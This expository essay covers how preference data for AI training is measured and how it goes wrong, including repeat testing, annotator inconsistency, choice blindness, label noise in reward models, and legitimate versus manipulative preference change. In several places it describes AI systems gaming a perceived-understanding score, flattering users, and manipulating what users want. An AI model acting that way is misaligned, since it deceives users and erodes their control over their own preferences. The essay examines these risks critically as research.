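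The scale also measures only what people perceive, so the essayist, having just finished a draft, might give a flattering assistant top marks on all six statements. Hegemann and colleagues suggest testing the scale as a training signal, but warn that a system trained to raise its score could learn to seem understanding without being so. They recommend pairing it with behavioural measures that don't depend on the user's impression. For this assistant, the designer could count how many of the problems an editor finds in the draft were already in the assistant's comments.

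## Testing whether an answer is stable

If the essayist's score on that questionnaire falls from 3.3 to 2.9 next month, the assistant may have got worse, or her answers may just vary that much from month to month. The designer can't tell which without knowing how much her answers vary when nothing has changed. Similarly, if the essayist clicks on the gentler of two comments, she might pick the other one on another day. The designer has to ask for an answer more than once to find out how far to trust it.

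### A test plan

Two sessions about two weeks apart are enough to run the four stability checks introduced earlier. In the first, the writer makes 40 choices, each between a gentle and a blunt version of the same comment on an old essay. In the second, she sees all 40 pairs again, but most of them have changed in one respect:

| Second session | What a different answer may mean |
|---|---|
| Ten pairs come back exactly as they were | She has no view, she wavers, or she has changed her mind |
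| Ten come back with the question reworded | She was responding to the wording |
| Ten come back with left and right reversed | She was responding to position, perhaps by taking the first acceptable comment |
| Ten come back as separate comments to rate out of ten | Choosing and rating bring different things to her mind, as they did with the bets in Las Vegas |
| At the end, she explains what the key words meant to her | She and the designer were talking about different things |

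Two weeks pass before every repeat, so all four sets will contain some contradictions. The exact repeats show how many to expect from the delay alone. If writers contradict themselves on 18% of the exact repeats and 30% of the reworded ones, the new wording probably accounts for the extra 12 percentage points. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 200 repeats of each kind, or ten of each kind from each of 20 writers. It takes more if some writers contradict themselves much more often than others.

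A single writer's consistency is harder to measure. If she contradicts herself on four of 20 exact repeats, her true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat in the same session. For routine work, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items. In their example, a developer who pays $5,000 for 10,000 judgments would pay $250 more to repeat 5% of them. At that rate, each annotator would have to judge 300 to 400 items to produce 15 to 20 repeats, which is reasonable for a paid annotator but not for someone setting up an assistant.

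Rewording a question to test whether an answer is stable must not change the question's meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a substitute for "Is this response helpful?" They reject "Is this response accurate and complete?" as a substitute for "Is this response accurate?" because it adds completeness as a second standard.

The designer can show some pairs twice within each session to tell wavering from a real change of mind. A writer who has changed her mind between sessions will give consistent answers within each session but different answers across them. One who wavers will contradict herself about as often within a session as between sessions, unless she remembers her first answer and repeats it.

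None of these repeats will reveal whether the essayist always reads "helpful" as "informative". If she does, she will choose the more informative comment in both sessions, on either side of the screen and under either wording, and will rate it higher. The designer will conclude that she has a stable preference for comments that help her revise, even though the essayist may not know what to do with the comments she picked.

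The designer can find this out by asking the writer what made a comment helpful. She can also show the writer two comments to compare, one full of facts the writer can't act on and the other a plain instruction the writer can follow. She should do both at the end of the second session, because a writer who has to define "helpful" at the start may stick to that definition. A developer with thousands of annotators can't ask them all, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 and checking whether different groups treat the same items differently.

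### How inconsistency limits prediction

Say the writer chooses the gentle version of a particular comment 90% of the time, and each choice is independent of the last. She departs from her usual answer in 10% of trials. Two trials disagree when exactly one of them is a departure, so the chance of disagreement is

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 18%

Studies of stability may report either the departure rate or the disagreement rate. A reader who compares a departure rate of 10% in one study with a disagreement rate of 18% in another could easily conclude that the second group was less stable, when the two groups were equally stable.

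Her inconsistency also limits how well any system can predict her choices. The best a system can do is always predict "gentle", which is right 90% of the time. A bigger model or more data can't improve on that unless the system also learns what explains the exceptions, for example that she prefers blunt comments in the morning.

Usually the designer knows only how often people disagree with themselves across many pairs, which doesn't determine the exact limit on a system's accuracy. Suppose a writer always gives the same answer on 64% of pairs and effectively tosses a coin on the other 36%. She contradicts herself on half of those, so her disagreement rate is also 18%, but no system can predict more than 82% of her choices (64% plus half of 36%). A disagreement rate of 18% is compatible with any limit from 82% to 90%. If a system already predicts 80% of this writer's choices, the designer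 has little to gain from improving it.

The limit applies to predicting the writer's next click. A designer who wants the assistant to match the writer's usual answer should test it against the majority of several answers. If the writer chooses the gentle version 90% of the time, the majority of three choices will be gentle about 97% of the time.

### Repeated choices about kidney patients

Keswani and colleagues invited people to five sessions in which they chose between hypothetical kidney patients. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, so people who attended three to five sessions saw each one six to ten times. The software shuffled the patients' features and swapped their sides to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the two easiest scenarios, seven of the eight features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four favoured each patient.

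Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often on the harder scenarios. By the arithmetic above, two answers to the same scenario would disagree at most about 11% to 32% of the time.

The upper figure of 20% is worse than it sounds. Keswani and colleagues used the same six to ten choices to identify each person's usual answer and to count departures from it, so someone who tossed a coin every time would appear to depart from it only about 34% to 38% of the time. At 20%, the average participant was more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin.

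Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability was not just random noise. People changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult, when they weighed more features and, to a modest degree, when they took longer to decide. But random noise would also produce more reversals on difficult choices, because a small shift in mood can change a choice between two closely matched patients. The finding still suggests that a designer who repeats only easy items will overestimate how stable people's answers are.

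To look for lasting changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions. Agreement between the models declined as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to only 60 choices each will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, so the decline in agreement over time is better evidence of a lasting change than the disagreement itself.

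People with unstable answers were also harder for AI models to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and on the stability of the models fitted to them. They then compared the 147 people in the stable half on both measures with the 153 in the unstable half on both. When they trained a small neural network on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. With a single language model trained on everybody's choices, the gap was 5 points, although this model made more errors for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random choices. For the unstable group, errors also rose as people made more choices after the training data ended, a trend that was significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

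Dropout makes the 6% to 20% harder to generalise. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 of those completed three or more sessions and only 132 completed all five. The main results describe about a third of the people who passed the checks. The true instability may be higher if those who came back were more careful than those who left, or lower if some people left because they had firm views and were bored. Each repeated scenario appeared twice in the first session, so an analyst could investigate this by comparing the early consistency of people who left with that of people who stayed.

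The study was also short. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Keswani and colleagues expect that preferences might change more over longer periods. The essayist changed her answer after a month and a rejection, but participants in the study had no comparable experience. They were members of the public choosing between imaginary patients, so they never learned how a choice turned out.

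Some judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, with 5 as the top score, and later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. For each of three kinds of similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, and no rating moved by more than one point. Judging similarity mostly requires looking closely at two texts, whereas choosing who gets a kidney requires weighing things like years of life against years of waiting. Judging whether a comment misquotes the essay is probably like rating similarity, while deciding how blunt the comment should be is closer to choosing who gets a kidney.

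### Accidental repeats in two datasets

Most developers work with datasets that weren't designed to test stability. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two such datasets for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once.

The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), whose survey participants also talked to language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. Up to four models answered each opening message. The one the participant rated highest then continued the conversation, giving two responses to every later message.

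Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same message. One person wrote "Hello" on different occasions, received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to mistakes such as not reading the response, and one to a real but unsettled view.

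The 57% covers only the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores disagreed, so it does not mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. If the dataset had also contained 1,000 repeats with matching scores, the figure would still have been 57%, even though non-attitudes would have made up only about 2% of all the repeats.

The labels are also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't ask people what they had been thinking, so they judged from the content whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They labelled all 18 cases of small talk and seven of the eight factual questions as non-attitudes, but none of the other 18 cases. They see this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it partly follows from how they assigned the labels. Someone might well dislike a stock greeting on one occasion and find it adequate on another.

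Some of the repeats may have occurred at the same time, because a model that gives two responses to a short message may produce the same words twice, side by side. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), participants rated both responses and then chose one. Someone who had to choose between identical replies might have scored one higher just to mark the choice. This can't fully explain the three scores for the greeting, because participants never saw more than two responses from one model at once, but it could explain some of the other cases.

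The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of requests that were worded differently but alike in substance, and found three. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown.

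Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these gaps to the wording, but without exact repeats they can't show how much people's ratings would have varied with identical wording. Judging by the averages, wording seems to have mattered more for some pairs than for others. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so people found the first more alarming, though it may actually have been more dangerous. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Since some people rated the first question higher and others the second, a shared reaction to the wording can't be the main cause. The cause could be random variation, or people may have interpreted the questions in their own ways.

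### The harm verdicts that flipped

In the best-known result from this analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict between harmful and not harmful on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues first sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of that person's ratings, and counted people with relatively more variation within themes as more inconsistent. To get the majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

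This measure of inconsistency doesn't show whether people change their answers. Someone who gives 5 to a question about protecting children online and 95 to a request for help deceiving children would count as inconsistent, because both belong to the same theme, even if she would give the same ratings every time. A rater who gives everything about children a score near 100 would look very consistent. PluriHarms contains many contrasts between harmless and harmful requests on the same theme. It generated 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 to cover the whole range.

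The filter may therefore have removed people who made fine distinctions and kept those who were strict about whole topics. In line with this, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters tend to give more permissive verdicts. It could equally mean that their consistency measure partly measures strictness, in which case the flips show only that stricter raters give stricter verdicts.

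The figure of 18.6% may also be too high. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters counted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. If the analysis covered all 150 requests, removing the inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts. The two counts together make 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons. PluriHarms also deliberately includes many borderline requests, which a small shift in scores can move across the cutoff of 50. A dataset of mostly clear cases would have fewer changed verdicts.

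The analysis shows that the choice of raters can change a verdict, especially in small groups, but not that the remaining raters' verdicts were closer to what people really think. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters this way would produce a better reward model.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

Many statisticians would respond to these findings by improving the model rather than questioning whether the answers are preferences. A model of noisy choices can include a separate error rate for each annotator, a separate difficulty for each item, and a term for position. The designer used a position term to separate the writer's liking for gentle comments from the advantage of being on the left.

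Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that a single model would blur the difference between non-attitudes, which a developer should discard, and constructed preferences, which still carry some information. They also argue that a standard noise model is worst at handling errors that lean in one direction, as they believe the errors in the harm ratings do.

A model can easily represent a lean in people's answers, but only if the data reveal it. Suppose writers choose the sharper comment 40% of the time when the screen calls it "blunt" and 60% of the time when it says "frank". If everyone sees "frank", 10,000 choices will put the figure at 60%, give or take about one percentage point, with no sign that the word made a difference. If half of the writers see each word, one extra term in the model will capture the effect.

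Better noise models therefore still depend on the test plan, which produces the repeats and varied wordings they require. The designer also can't use them to decide whether the set-up screen should say "blunt" or "frank". And if the essayist always reads "helpful" as "informative", her answers will be consistent, so a noise model won't detect the misreading.

### Swapping people's answers

Another kind of test changes a person's recorded answer instead of the question. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that the option they rejected has replaced the one they chose. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu tested whether this also happens when people compare responses from an AI system.

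Fifty people each made 20 choices between two responses. After some of the choices, a page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the person to justify the choice. For four of the 20 choices, the page showed the response that the person had rejected. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people detected none of their four swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

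People who missed a swap may still have had a good reason for their choice. To notice the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, with no label and only one text on the page, and they may have forgotten the details. They may also have noticed that something was wrong and not mentioned it, especially if they trusted the website more than their memory. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that the response was not the one they had selected. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected to it.

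The justifications are evidence that many of the choices were not arbitrary:

| What the justification referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |
| The person noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

In 69 cases, people justified their choice by describing strengths of a response that was no longer on the page. They seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing that the text had changed. Language models did most of the classification, and a second round of checks reclassified 13 cases, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the counts would have to be far off to support the idea that people generally had no reasons for their choices.

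Repeating the original choices would test this more directly. If the essayist picks the same comment nine times out of ten but misses a swap, her preference is stable and she remembers poorly what was on the screen. If she picks it five times out of ten, she may have no preference. Wu leaves repeated testing to future research, so the experiment can't separate these cases. Many of the choices may have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

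People notice more swaps when they already have views on the subject. In an earlier study of moral and political attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed 33% to 50% of the changes at the time. They still missed at least half, though they presumably cared more about these questions than about someone else's conversation with a chatbot.

Wu argues that it makes no difference to training whether people fail to notice a swap or notice it and stay silent, because the label is wrong either way. That would be true if the software had recorded the wrong choice. But in ordinary annotation, the software records the click and nobody swaps anything afterwards, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. It suggests that people would rarely catch a recording error, and that an explanation collected after the choice may describe whatever is on the screen.

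A false record can also change what people want. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and altering their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If the assistant's summary wrongly lists gentle comments as the essayist's preference, she may miss the mistake and start choosing gentle comments because of it. The designer should therefore show her the comments she actually chose and the ones she rejected when she reviews the summary.

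### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. The experiment used 160,800 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Annotators had marked the better response in each pair. Wu reversed a random share of these labels, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on pairs with unchanged labels.

The effect of random reversals is easiest to see with the Bradley-Terry score. The writer who chose gentle comments 75% of the time had a score difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If the software reverses 10% of her labels, gentle comments appear to win 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and the difference falls to 0.85. This table shows her score beside the accuracy that the smaller of Wu's two reward models lost:

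| Labels reversed | Share of choices recorded as gentle | Score difference | Accuracy lost in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | – |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The gentle comment keeps the higher score until half of the labels are wrong, but the gap between the scores shrinks much sooner. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model's average gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 32.6%. A developer who checks only which comment scores higher could miss this.

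Smaller gaps may matter even if the ranking survives, because the damaged models also became worse at choosing responses. Wu had each version pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%. The damaged models' own scores for their picks kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so the problem wasn't visible in those scores. Because the test used a reward model to judge the picks, we don't know how much of the difference people would have noticed.

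Reversals did far more damage when they fell on close pairs. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, and this almost destroyed the models' ability to tell good responses from bad ones. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Real data may contain the more damaging kind of reversal, because people in the kidney study contradicted themselves most on hard choices. However, people who waver on a close pair still give their more usual answer at least half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. If annotators tossed a coin on the closest 30% of pairs, about 15% of all labels would be reversed, and the developer could find many of those pairs by asking the same people again.

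## Deciding which answer counts when people change their minds

Asking again also shows that some people have changed their minds. Suppose the essayist gives five stars to a comment that praises her opening, and a week later types "please be harsher". The designer must decide which answer the assistant should follow when it comments on her next draft.

The two answers may not conflict. Five stars could mean she enjoyed the praise, while "be harsher" describes what she needs before an editor reads the essay. The designer can check by asking whether she liked reading the comment and, separately, whether she wants more like it. If she liked it but doesn't want more, her preference may never have changed, and the designer was wrong to treat the stars as a request for more praise.

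### Why an answer changes

If she really does want something different now, there are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | What may have happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | An editor found a hole in her argument that the assistant had missed | She wants harsher comments on arguments but not on style |
| Reflection | She thought about why she wants comments at all | She can apply her new view to unfamiliar cases, and still holds it a week later |
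| Changed circumstances | Her deadline moved, so she has time to rewrite | Her old answer returns with the next tight deadline |
| Fatigue | It was midnight and she clicked whatever was nearest | Her answers got faster and more uniform that night, and her old answer returns after a rest |
| Influence by the system | Weeks of praise made praise worthless to her | Writers who received a different mix of comments don't change in the same way |

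Several of these can happen at once. She learns from the editor's letter that her argument has a hole, but the letter is also a rejection, and it hurts. If she still wants harsher comments a month later, when the hurt has faded but she still knows about the hole, the information is more likely than the hurt to have changed her mind.

The designer needs an experiment to test for influence. With the writers' consent, she could randomly assign 100 of them to get mostly praise for two weeks and another 100 to get a mixture. If 40 writers in the praise group and 15 in the other group then ask for harsher comments, the praise probably produced about 25 of the 40 requests. The designer still wouldn't know whether the essayist's request was one of the 25.

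Researchers often can't tell from choices alone why people's answers changed. In the kidney study, people whose answers to repeated scenarios were relatively stable tended to rely on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues give two possible reasons. People may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are. Timing might help distinguish the two, since ordinary tiredness should lift between sessions. A tired person would start each session using many features and use fewer as it went on. Boredom with the whole study might not lift between sessions, though.

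Among the least stable participants, the measured shift in how much each feature counted rose steeply over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74). But the measure adds up all changes since the first session, so it can never fall, and it would rise even for someone answering at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need data about people's reasons. They asked participants how they had decided only at the end of the fifth session, so they had no earlier explanations to compare.

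### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Knowing why someone changed their mind doesn't always show which answer to follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that preferences change through adaptation, drift, learning, reflection or volition (deciding to want something else). Learning is the easiest case, because the later answer is better informed. But suppose the essayist gradually comes to care less about argument and more about how her sentences sound. She hasn't learned that she was wrong before, and neither version of her is more rational. The paper warns that an assistant built simply to serve her current preferences may shift or manipulate them. Avoiding that requires some account of which changes are legitimate.

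Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also stress that people have preferences about how their preferences change. The essayist may be glad for a good editor to change her taste, but would object if software did it by flattering her. A designer can ask about these preferences directly, before the assistant has had much chance to influence the answer.

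One reasonable test is whether the influence would still work if she could see how it operated. A comment that points out a contradiction can change what she wants by giving her a reason, which she can check against the page. If the assistant gets warmer whenever she is about to close the window, that may also change what she wants, but probably only until she notices. The test doesn't settle every case, because some people know they are being flattered and enjoy it anyway.

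### Whether thinking about it improves an answer

Some psychologists have found that thinking can make answers worse, so the answer the essayist gives after thinking it over may not be the one the designer should go by.

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students gave their preferences among strawberry jams, and those who analysed the reasons for their feelings agreed less with expert ratings. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than the control group did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, and that evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. If so, asking the essayist why she likes a comment could lead her to judge comments by the qualities that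 are easiest to explain, such as length.

However, agreement with experts is a poor test of someone's own taste. A student who likes very sweet jam isn't mistaken because the experts prefer it sharper. Expert opinion is more relevant to courses, since experts may know which ones are well taught, but a student can still have good reasons to want a different course. Poor criteria are also only one possible explanation. If analysing reasons just made people's answers more random, those answers would match the experts' less closely, and almost anyone else's too. The studies are better evidence that giving reasons can change an answer than that it makes the answer worse.

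A later experiment by Timothy Wilson and others avoided this problem by letting people judge their choices by their own standard. Participants chose an art poster to take home, some after listing what they liked and disliked about the posters. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, those who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their posters. But satisfaction is a weaker test of a comment than of a poster, because a comment has to help the essayist revise.

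Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, who describe the poster experiment, tested whether thinking hard makes ratings less consistent. Students rated a set of objects and then rated them again 40 to 50 minutes later. Some had instructions to think very hard and find clear reasons, and others to go by first impressions. The ratings were marks on an unnumbered line, which the researchers scored from −25 to 25, so a rating could change by up to 50 points. The table shows the average changes in the first four experiments:

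| Students | What they rated | Thinking hard | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Chinese characters | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 73 | Paintings | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 60 | Jellybean flavours | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 90 | Apartments with nine listed features | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| The same 90 | Apartments with three listed features | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The jellybean experiment also had a group with no instructions about how to think, whose ratings changed by 3.4 points. This suggests that thinking hard made ratings less consistent, not that first impressions made them more consistent. In the fifth experiment, all 93 students deliberated about Chinese characters. Their ratings changed by 5.6 points when they judged only symmetry, 6.8 when they chose their own reasons, and 7.3 when they had to consider five qualities. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis conclude that deliberation makes people weigh complex information inconsistently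 but does little harm when they have only one thing to weigh.

These results don't show that the essayist should avoid reflecting. In the first experiment, the students who thought "very hard" spent an average of 4.6 seconds on each character in the first session, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others. Looking at a character for two more seconds is very different from working out what she wants from criticism. Her first impressions could also be perfectly consistent and still lead her to choose comments that don't help, for example if she responds warmly to any compliment.

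The statistics are fragile too. The difference between the effects on complex and simple apartments was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The main results of the five experiments all have p-values of about 0.03 to 0.05. Whatever the size of the true effect, only about one test in nine would fall in that range, so five such results suggest some selection, perhaps because less successful experiments went unpublished.

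The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks have criticised the wider research that explains much of human decision-making by unconscious processes. They argue that much of the evidence fails to replicate, according to *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of their 2023 book *Open Minded*. This is a good reason to look for direct replications of the jam and jellybean results before designing anything around them, although failures elsewhere don't show that these results are wrong.

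Some reflection also takes much longer than anything in those five experiments. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* opens with Benjamin Franklin's advice to the scientist Joseph Priestley. Franklin listed points for and against a decision over three or four days, then waited another day or two in case he thought of anything new. The essayist could do the same with her feedback settings, so that she would consider them in several moods and probably at more than one stage of a draft.

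### What a reflective dialogue can show

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a system that helps people reflect. In one study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game, where a character picks apples in an orchard divided among four owners. In the other, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should act when every option will harm someone.

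Each person first explained their reactions to a few examples. A language model then guessed which features they were using, suggested others, and asked why these did or didn't matter. People who changed their minds could go back and revise their explanations. Next, the system asked about the example it found hardest to predict. Afterwards, each person labelled 50 new cases, and a language model that had read the conversation tried to predict some of the labels. For comparison, a version without the reflective exchange had only the examples and the person's explanations of them. Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on up to 30 of each person's labels:

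| Method | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points for respect (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). It added 12 points for the car dilemmas, but with only nine people the interval was wide (4 to 27).

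Blair and colleagues show that a record of someone's reflections helps a model predict that person's labels. They take the results as evidence that structured reflection works, but each person labelled the cases only once, after the dialogue, and both versions of the system tried to predict those same labels. The comparison therefore can't show whether reflecting made the labels better, or whether people would have given the same ones a week later.

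It also can't show where people's standards came from. Several participants said the system's suggestions had prompted them to reconsider what respect meant. As with other interviews by a language model, the conversation would predict their labels well whether they already held a standard or got it from the system.

The dialogue was also slow, taking more than 18 minutes on average for the car dilemmas. Labelling 50 cases took about 12 minutes, so 30 labels would take roughly seven. In that study, a simple network trained on a person's own labels was also more accurate than the dialogue. Dialogue had the advantage for respect, where people agreed less about the labels and a network trained on everyone's data did no better than guessing. People probably disagree about "blunt" in the same way, so a dialogue could help the essayist explain what she means by it.

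To find out whether reflection improves the writers' answers, the designer would need a comparison group that doesn't reflect. Half of the writers could have the dialogue while the other half spent the same time describing their last essay. Both groups would then choose a tone, use the assistant for a month, and say which comments had helped. If the writers who reflected changed their settings less and found more of the comments useful, that would be good evidence that reflection improves the answers.

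### Asking which value is wiser

Another use of dialogue is to look for what the conflicting answers have in common. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value by what someone pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship.

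In this method, GPT-4 interviews people about what they attend to. If they get stuck, it asks for a story from their own lives or about someone they admire. It then writes a "values card" with a title and a short list of what they look for, and they can edit the card. The essayist's card for Monday might be called "Keeping going" and list "passages that make me want to write the next one". A week later, it might be called "Facing the reader" and list "places where a stranger would stop believing me".

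Next, people judge whether one value is wiser than another in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. The essayist might decide that she really wants "problems I can fix tomorrow morning". That would cover her needs to face the reader and to keep going, so she would have a reason to prefer it other than that it is her latest answer.

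This is also their argument against averaging values. People's values differ partly because their situations differ, and they can change as people learn. Averaging would ignore both facts and choose, in their words, "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". The argument works well when a later value really includes what mattered in the earlier one, but it doesn't help with drift, where the essayist has simply stopped caring about something.

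Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people representative of the US population by age, sex and politics. Participants considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three requests, about abortion, a disobedient child, or the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Nearly all (97%) ended up with a values card, and the median time was 15 minutes. The resulting network had 85 values and 100 links. Each link meant that most of the people asked thought one value was wiser than another in some context. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position.

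These figures show that people found the process acceptable, but not that the values at the top were wiser. People voted on short stories that GPT-4 wrote to make a fictional person's move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A designer could test for this by having the model write a story in each direction and showing the two stories to different groups of readers. If 70% of one group approve of moving from "Keeping going" to "Facing the reader", and 65% of the other approve of the reverse, they are mostly responding to the storytelling.

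Some evidence suggests that the method can bring out relevant experience. The most common value among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy", and it rose in the ranking as more votes came in. However, this is one example, and only 22% of the 60 conversations with these participants produced that value. For a writing assistant, the method could help a designer choose default settings, perhaps by revealing what writers with many rejections have learned to look for. But other writers' votes can't determine what this essayist wants, so her own judgments should decide her settings.

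### Governing change instead of satisfying a snapshot

So far the designer has been choosing between answers that already exist. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that she should also control how the assistant affects future answers. If the assistant aims only to satisfy what the essayist wants at a given moment, it can succeed by changing what she wants. They therefore treat her preferences and beliefs as things the assistant acts on, like the draft itself, and propose limits on how it may change them:

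| Limit | What it would mean for the essayist |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her nightly wish for praise shouldn't keep undermining her commitment to write well |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she should approve of how the assistant treated her |
| Bounded influence | The assistant shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | She shouldn't become more mistaken about facts, such as how readers respond to her essays |
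| Empowerment under uncertainty | When the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open |

No single limit is enough. Reflective endorsement, for example, depends on what she wants at the end. An assistant that taught her to love praise would pass, because she would look back and approve of all the praise. This could easily happen, since people in the flattery experiments came to trust the flattering chatbot more. Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases by comparing people who use the assistant with what they would have wanted under some baseline. At time t, the gap is

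Δ(t) = d(average preferences with the assistant, average preferences under the baseline)

where d is a measure of distance. Suppose writers rate how blunt they want comments to be on a five-point scale. Over three months, the average falls to 2.7, 2.4 and then 2.1 among writers with the assistant, while it stays at 3.0 in a comparison group. The monthly gaps are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which add up to 1.8. If the designer allowed a total of 2 and a gap of 0.5 in any one month, the assistant would break the monthly limit in the second month.

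The formula compares averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If half the writers moved to 1 and half to 5, the average would stay at 3 and the gap would be zero. The limit for each period restricts only the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on speed. A gap of 0.5 could open overnight. To limit speed, a designer would have to measure how much the gap grows from one period to the next.

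The choice of baseline matters even more. A good human editor might raise a writer's appetite for criticism from 3 to 4 within months. This would count as a large influence compared with no feedback, but few people would want to prevent it. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on context, and suggest comparing educational systems with a human tutor. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction. The designer therefore has to decide much of what counts as legitimate change when she picks the baseline, so the formula can't define it for her.

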